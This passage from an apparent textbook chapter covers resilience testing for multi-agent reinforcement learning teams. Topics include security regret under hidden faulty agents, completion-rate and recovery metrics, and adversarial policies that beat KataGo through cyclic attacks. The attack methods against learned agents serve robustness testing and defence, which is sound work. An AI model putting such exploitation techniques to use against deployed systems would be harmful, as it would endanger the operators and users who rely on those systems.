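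In his simplest example, machines arranged in a ring pass a permission from one to the next. The same method could be used to decide which of four factory agents may enter a narrow belt. Each agent stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number of the agent before it in the ring, with the first agent reading the last agent's number.

1. The first agent has permission if its number equals the last agent's. When it has finished, it adds 1 to its own number, going back to 0 after 3.
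2. Any other agent has permission if its number differs from that of the agent before it. When it has finished, it copies that number.

In normal operation, exactly one agent has permission. Suppose a power surge scrambles the numbers to 0, 2, 1, 3. The second, third and fourth agents now all have permission. If the second finishes first, the numbers become 0, 0, 1, 3, and two agents have permission. If the third finishes next, the numbers become 0, 0, 0, 3, and only the fourth has permission. From then on, permission passes around the ring as it did before the surge.

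The guarantee holds only once the disturbance is over and every agent is following the rules again, which corresponds to Li and colleagues' definition of resilience. Until the numbers have settled, two agents may enter the belt at the same time. If an agent breaks down permanently while it holds the permission, it never passes it on, and the ring stops. Self-stabilisation therefore suits transient faults, but a permanently faulty agent still needs to be removed or bypassed.

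A designer can borrow the idea for learned policies by starting training episodes in jammed and disordered states as well as normal ones. This doesn't guarantee recovery from every state, since a neural network may handle one jam well and fail in another that looks similar. There are also physical states that no policy can recover from, such as four robots wedged together so that none can move.

### Learning while the faulty members stay hidden

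A team might also keep learning how to work around its faulty members without identifying them. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) examines how far this can succeed. In its model, a central learner plans an action for every agent at each step. An unknown but fixed group of agents sees the plan and may replace its own actions. The learner observes only its plan, the reward and the next state, so it never learns which actions the agents actually took.

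The goal is a policy with the highest worst-case value. Let $v^*$ be the best value any policy can guarantee, and $W(\pi_k)$ the value guaranteed by the policy that the learner uses in episode $k$. The *security regret* after $K$ episodes is the total shortfall, and Sun and Wang split it into two parts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^*-W(\pi_k)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v^*-m_k\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(m_k-W(\pi_k)\big)$$

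Here $m_k$ is the expected return in episode $k$ given what the faulty agents actually do. The first sum on the right compares this return with the best guarantee. The second, which the researchers call the *response gap*, measures how much lower the faulty agents could have made the return.

The learner cannot see the response gap, and Sun and Wang prove that no algorithm can eliminate it. Two factories that meet the conditions of their theorem show why. Each has a north belt and a south belt, and using either earns 1 point if nobody blocks it. A hostile agent can block only the north belt in one factory and only the south belt in the other, but it has never blocked anything in either. The learner therefore earns 1 point in every episode with either belt in either factory, so it cannot tell which belt is safe. In at least one of the factories, it will use the vulnerable belt at least half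 the time on average, and its security regret will grow by at least half a point per episode forever. Knowing which agent is hostile would not help, because the learner would still not know what that agent could do.

The first sum is easier to control. Sun and Wang give an algorithm whose expected security regret, leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most

$$H^2 S\sqrt{AK} \;+\; \text{the expected response gap}$$

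for episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ joint actions. If the faulty agents always do the greatest possible harm, the response gap is zero and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero as the learner gains experience. An attacker that holds back is worse for the learner in this respect than one that attacks with full force every time, because only the second reveals what the team has to guard against. The same is true of a dormant fault.

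The first term falls below the largest possible regret only after about $H^2S^2A$ episodes. For the four-agent factory, with 50 steps and 1,296 joint actions, that is 3.2 million episodes multiplied by the square of the number of states, and the omitted constants would increase it further. The algorithm must also solve a difficult optimisation problem in every episode. The researchers assume a solver for this problem and do not claim that a fast one exists. The result therefore shows what is possible in principle for a learner that sees the full state and plans for all the agents.

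It does show that a team can approach its best worst-case performance without identifying any faulty member, provided that the faults show up. What the learner should do also depends on what the attacker knows. The learner has an optimal policy that never randomises if the faulty agents see the plan before they act, but it may need to randomise if they must choose without seeing it, as agent 1 did in the two-agent game when it played T one time in eleven.

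## Testing whether a team is resilient

In Sun and Wang's example of the two belts, the vulnerable belt works perfectly until a hostile agent blocks it, so months of normal operation would not reveal the danger. Designers therefore have to cause faults on purpose, preferably in a simulator, and measure how well the rest of the team copes. Testing typically takes up half the development cost of ordinary software, according to the 2020 paper by Phan and colleagues, but learned systems still lacked comparable methods and tools. That paper and its 2021 successor suggest a procedure with four steps:

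1. Choose a measure of performance per unchanged agent.
2. Train the test agents separately from the team.
3. Vary how many agents change, and which ones.
4. Report separately how the team does with its training partners, with cooperative newcomers and in the worst case.

### Counting only the agents that still work

The return is a poor measure of resilience, because a team with fewer working agents earns less even if those agents do everything right. Phan and colleagues instead use the *completion rate*, the share of protagonists (agents that have not turned hostile) that finish their jobs. If one of four agents turns hostile and two of the other three finish, the rate is 0.67.

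Small differences in how completion is defined can change the result. In the 2020 paper, an agent has to finish its tasks and reach the exit to count as complete, while the formula in the 2021 paper requires only an empty task list. An agent that finishes its tasks and then gets stuck in front of the exit therefore counts as a success only under the 2021 formula.

In predator-prey, Phan and colleagues divide the number of prey that protagonists catch by the number of protagonists. A catch needs a second predator within sight, but only the predator that reaches the prey gets the credit. A protagonist therefore gains nothing by this measure when it helps a newcomer make a catch, even though a good teammate should help. A factory owner would also want to know the total output, since three agents that finish their own jobs may still leave a quarter of the work undone.

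### Three sets of tests

The 2021 paper divides the tests into three sets:

| Test set | Who joins the team | Share of places they take | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Nobody | 0 | Performance with training partners |
| Cooperation | Sound agents from another training run | 1/2 | Compatibility with newcomers |
| Failure | Antagonists from another training run | 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 | Performance when members do harm |

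Before training the teams they wanted to compare, Phan and colleagues trained ten groups of test agents for the cooperation set and ten for each of the three failure levels. Every team then faced the same 40 groups, which makes the comparison fair and avoids training a new attacker for each team.

Each of the 40 tests was run 50 times after every ten episodes of training. That is 2,000 test episodes per round, or eight million over a full training run of 40,000 episodes. The repeated tests showed that the version of RADAR with a single protagonist got worse after an early peak. Testing only the finished team would have taken 2,000 episodes but missed the peak. Testing this often is practical only in a small, fast simulator.

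The failure set contains only agents that learned to do harm. A designer who expects ordinary breakdowns should add agents that stop for various lengths of time, agents with faulty cameras and agents that act at random. A team that avoids hostile robots well can still get stuck waiting behind one that has stopped working.

### How often antagonists expose a flaw

Test agents also differ in quality, and a weak set of antagonists makes any team look resilient. In 2020, Phan and colleagues measured the quality of their antagonists by the *flaw probability*, the share of protagonists that fail to finish when these antagonists are in the team:

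$$P_{\text{flaw}} = 1 - R_{\text{complete}}$$

They averaged it over six kinds of protagonists. For each combination of protagonists and antagonists, they drew 50 random pairs of training runs and played 100 episodes with each pair.

Agents that acted at random had the lowest flaw probability, and it exceeded 0.5 only in the team of eight. All the trained antagonists scored above 0.6, except those trained with QMIX in the team of four. QMixMax's antagonists scored highest in the team of four, at 0.67, and antagonists trained with independent Q-learning at a ratio of 0.75 scored highest in the team of eight, at 0.71.

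Phan and colleagues conclude that trained antagonists detect flaws more reliably than random replacements. But the comparison favours the trained antagonists because they replaced more of the team. Random agents took half of the places (four in the team of eight), while trained antagonists took three-quarters or all but one (six or seven). A fair test would replace the same number of agents in both cases.

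The flaw probability also includes failures that the antagonists did not cause. In the team of eight, the independent learners trained without antagonists never finished a job in any test. They are one of the six kinds of protagonists, so their failures add about 0.17 to the flaw probability of every set of antagonists. Subtracting the failures that occur without any antagonist would be more informative. If a team completes 95 per cent of its jobs normally and 60 per cent under attack, the antagonists account for 35 of the 40 percentage points of failure.

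### Why an average can favour the wrong team

Suppose a factory owner has to choose between two teams with the following invented completion rates:

| Test | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative newcomers | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| A quarter of the places hostile | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Half hostile | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Three-quarters hostile | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.5625 | 0.60 |
| Worst case | 0.30 | 0.05 |

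Team B has the higher mean and wins three of the four tests, but it almost stops working in the last one. Phan and colleagues report the lowest result over the cooperation and failure tests, because an average can give too much weight to tests in which a team does especially well. Judged by its lowest result, team A is better.

The mean would be the right measure if the four situations were equally likely and the owner cared only about the average chance that an unchanged agent finishes its job. If the first three are equally likely, team B has the higher average completion rate as long as the last makes up less than about 35 per cent of cases. Only team A suits an owner who needs at least a quarter of the unchanged agents to finish in every situation. Reporting all four numbers gives each owner enough information to decide, which neither summary does alone.

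The lowest result also depends partly on chance. Suppose a team's true completion rate is 0.60 in each of 40 tests, and each test has 50 episodes with a single protagonist. The lowest of the 40 results will average about 0.45 by chance alone, and adding more tests will lower that average further. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only between teams that took the same number of tests of the same length. Repeating the worst test with new episodes shows how much of the low score was due to chance.

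### What 300 runs without a failure prove

If four of sixteen agents are faulty, there are 1,820 possible groups of faulty agents. Suppose a designer draws a group at random for each of 300 runs, and the team never fails. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

which falls to 5 per cent at $p \approx 0.01$. The designer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent, but only for faults drawn in the same way as in the test.

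An intruder can choose which agents to target, and a test that draws groups at random may miss the worst choice. The 300 runs will cover about 277 of the 1,820 possible groups, so if the team always fails with one particular group, there is an 85 per cent chance that the test misses it. A random test would need about 5,450 runs to find that group with 95 per cent probability, while testing each group once takes 1,820 runs and is certain to find it. If the bad group causes a failure in only a tenth of its episodes, the designer needs 29 runs for each group, or nearly 53,000 in total, to find it with the same 95 per cent probability.

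This matters less in the factory than in a team with fixed roles. But even there, the same four robots may be harmless in one traffic situation and disastrous in another, and there are far too many possible situations to test one by one.

A directed search can find dangerous situations faster than random sampling. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for settings in which a trained team plays badly and collects varied examples. It does not require training an attacker or knowing how the team's networks are built. Such a search can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, the team may still have weaknesses in settings the search did not cover. For the same reason, Phan and colleagues do not consider ARTS suitable for verification. They call a team that passes a variety of tests resilient rather than correct.

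### Whether one kind of disturbance can stand in for another

Testing would be much cheaper if a team that withstood one kind of disturbance could be trusted with the others. Li and colleagues, who presented their study of 82,620 experiments at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, examined whether it can. The total is the product of four numbers:

$$5 \text{ random seeds} \times 27 \text{ test settings} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 34 \text{ training set-ups} = 82{,}620$$

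The researchers trained 3,060 sets of policies without disturbances, then tested each set under 27 conditions, counting each test as one experiment. One condition was normal operation, thirteen measured performance during a disturbance, and thirteen measured recovery from the state the disturbance left behind. The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors, or 26 years on a single one.

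Six of the thirteen disturbances distorted what agents observed, and six altered their actions. Each group of six included three types of disturbance (random, immediately harmful and trained to harm), each applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to a single agent. The thirteenth changed physical properties such as mass or speed, and only the worst of 50 trials counted.

Li and colleagues calculated how closely results were correlated for every pair of disturbances. Policies that did well under one kind of observation error also tended to do well under others, but results were significantly less correlated across observation errors, altered actions and physical changes. They also found a weaker correlation between disturbances of one agent and disturbances of all agents, though the statistical evidence for this was less strong.

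Li and colleagues describe these groups of disturbances as uncorrelated and conclude that robustness does not carry over between them. Their tests show only that some correlations are lower than others, not that the lower ones are zero. A team still needs separate tests for faulty observations, faulty actions and changed surroundings, each with one affected agent and with many.

MADDPG, the method that M3DDPG extends, coped better with altered actions, while MAPPO and the related HAPPO coped better with distorted observations. The researchers suggest that MADDPG benefits from the random noise added to agents' actions throughout training. None of the three was significantly better overall, so testing only one kind of disturbance would have given a misleading ranking.

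### Training choices that affected the results

Li and colleagues also varied fifteen settings of the training programs one at a time. In nine of the eighteen tasks, these settings influenced the results more than the choice of learning method did. The following changes helped on average:

- Saving the version of the team with the best combined score for normal performance, robustness and recovery, instead of the last version.
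- Letting the critic learn faster than the actor.
- Using *Leaky ReLU*, a function inside the network that still passes on a weak signal where the common ReLU passes on nothing.
- Encouraging more exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO.
- Switching off two common techniques, *GAE*, which uses the critic's own predictions to judge actions, and *PopArt*, which rescales the values that the critic learns.
- Giving agents separate networks if they have different roles. Sharing one network helped agents of the same type.

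With the best settings for each task, normal performance rose by an average of 53 per cent, robustness by 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. The same settings also improved ERNIE, a method designed to make teams more robust. When a new method is compared with a poorly tuned older one, the difference in results may therefore be due more to the tuning than to the methods.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. If designers keep the version with the best combined score, its score cannot be lower than the last version's, so part of the improvement follows from the selection rule. The disturbances used to choose a version also effectively become part of training. A designer should therefore reserve a second set of tests for the final evaluation, with disturbances that played no role in choosing the settings or the version.

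### Measuring recovery

A designer could run Li and colleagues' recovery test in the factory by making an agent stand on the entry belt for ten steps and saving the state of the resulting jam. The designer would then start the team from that state, with all its agents working again, and measure how many jobs it finishes. Permanent faults need other measures because this test only covers teams whose agents all work again.

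*Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* measures how much of its original performance a group keeps after its environment changes. If $U(M)$ is the performance in the original environment, a group is $C_K$-resilient if

$$U(M') \ge C_K\,U(M)$$

for every changed environment $M'$ within a distance $K$ of the original. The simplest way to measure the distance is to count the elementary changes, such as a blocked path or a moved reward. Since nobody can test every possible change, the experiments average over random ones.

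In one game, seven agents divide their time between harvesting apples and cleaning a river. Groups that did not communicate kept 62 per cent of their performance after small changes, 21 per cent after medium ones and 6 per cent after large ones. Groups whose messages were meant to reduce everyone's surprises kept 77, 43 and 27 per cent. The paper reports that every form of collaboration increased resilience, but the evidence is weaker for small changes. In a game with taxis, one of the communicating groups kept 67 per cent after small changes, the same as the group that did not communicate.

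A ratio of this kind can give a bad team a high score. A team that finishes 10 per cent of its jobs both before and after a fault scores a perfect 1, while one that falls from 90 to 60 per cent scores only 0.67. The researchers warn that even agents that do nothing could appear highly resilient, and they suggest a version that compares each result with the best achievable one. In their experiments, they also averaged performance over continued training after the change, so the scores include relearning, which a factory team with fixed policies cannot do.

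Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, compare a disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same team. They note the time $t_i$ at which the disturbance begins, the time $t_f$ of the lowest performance and the time $t_r$ by which the team should have recovered. $F$ is the team's output between $t_i$ and $t_f$ as a share of its normal output, and $G$ is the same share between $t_f$ and $t_r$. The score is

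$$J = \frac{t_i + F\,(t_f-t_i) + G\,(t_r-t_f)}{t_r}$$

Suppose a robot breaks down at step 10, output is lowest at step 20, and the recovery period ends at step 40. If the team produces 60 per cent of its normal output during the decline and 80 per cent during the recovery, the score is

$$\frac{10 + 0.6\times 10 + 0.8\times 20}{40} = 0.80$$

If the same thing happens 20 steps later, the score rises to 0.87, because the formula counts the time before the breakdown as perfect performance. Comparisons between teams therefore need faults that begin at the same time.

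The researchers calculate a score for each aspect of the group's welfare, such as total supply and fair distribution, and combine the scores with a *harmonic mean*, which gives more weight to low scores. Three scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.70 but a harmonic mean of 0.30. The harmonic mean suits a factory where good results on three lines cannot make up for a fourth that has stopped.

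For two disturbances in a row, with scores $J_1$ and $J_2$, they reward improvement:

$$\frac{J_1+J_2}{2}\,\big(1 + J_2 - J_1\big)$$

A team that scores 0.5 and then 0.7 gets 0.72, while a team that scores 0.7 both times gets only 0.70. The bonus for improvement makes sense for studying whether a group learns from disturbances, but it is a poor basis for choosing a team that has to work from the first day.

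Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the measure in a game in which agents harvest apples that grow back only if enough remain on the tree. In some runs, two extra agents joined temporarily and harvested without restraint. Scores were lower the longer they stayed. Agents using the language model GPT-4 scored higher than agents trained by reinforcement learning in these runs, but lower when the researchers removed apples from the trees.

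These scores do not show which group harvested more, because each score compares a group with its own undisturbed performance. The language-model agents often harvested so quickly that the trees disappeared. Any recovery score should therefore appear next to the team's normal output and its lowest output during the fault.

### New attackers against strong Go programs

Tests with a fixed set of antagonists can also miss weaknesses, as the board game Go shows. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker does not play Go well, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* notes that amateurs can easily defeat it. It wins by leading KataGo into situations where the program makes serious mistakes. Human experts learned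 to use the same trick without a computer's help.

Most of these attacks are *cyclic*. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo fails to protect. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove this weakness. For each defence, they froze the defended program and trained new attackers against it. The attackers could run the program's network on any position but could not look inside it.

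KataGo's developer first tried to defend the program by adding positions from cyclic attacks to its training games. The improved program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the improved program, and its win rate rose from 0 to 92 per cent, using only 8 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence. Another attacker used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer added examples of the new attacks to the training, but the researchers trained another attacker that won 56 per cent of its games against the updated program.

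The second defence resembles RADAR's alternating phases. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained an attacker against the program and then the program against that attacker. With moderate search before each move, the program usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), this protection did not extend to attackers absent from its training. A new attacker trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power won 81 per cent of its games. More search helped the program, but even when it examined 65,536 positions per move, the final attacker of the series won 42 per cent of its games.

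The third defence used a different type of neural network. Several other strong Go programs have the same weakness, and *Adversarial policies in Go* points out that they all used convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The researchers therefore trained a program with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but cyclic attacks beat it too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the cause is *self-play*, in which a program practises only against itself and may never meet the situations that would correct its mistake. Factory agents that train only with one another have a similar problem.

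Go should be an easy game to defend in. The programs are extremely strong, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the aim of the game is to beat a hostile opponent. A factory team should be harder to defend, because its agents must also cooperate and each sees only part of the floor. Passing a test against last year's antagonists is therefore weak evidence that the team could withstand an intruder who studies it.

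Unlike an attacker, a broken motor does not adapt to the team's defences, so a fixed set of realistic tests can give a reasonable estimate of how the team will perform under accidental faults. A factory owner can make an attack harder by limiting access to the robots' policies, but an intruder who takes over one robot gets a copy of its policy and can practise against it in a simulator.

If deliberate attacks are a concern, the designer should freeze the finished team and train several new attackers against it, as Littman did with his soccer players. Tseng and colleagues suggest measuring robustness partly by how much computing power a successful attack requires. The designer could then report, for example, that no attacker trained for 40,000 episodes reduced the completion rate below 0.4. If an attacker succeeds, the designer can add it to the training, but the next test will need new attackers.
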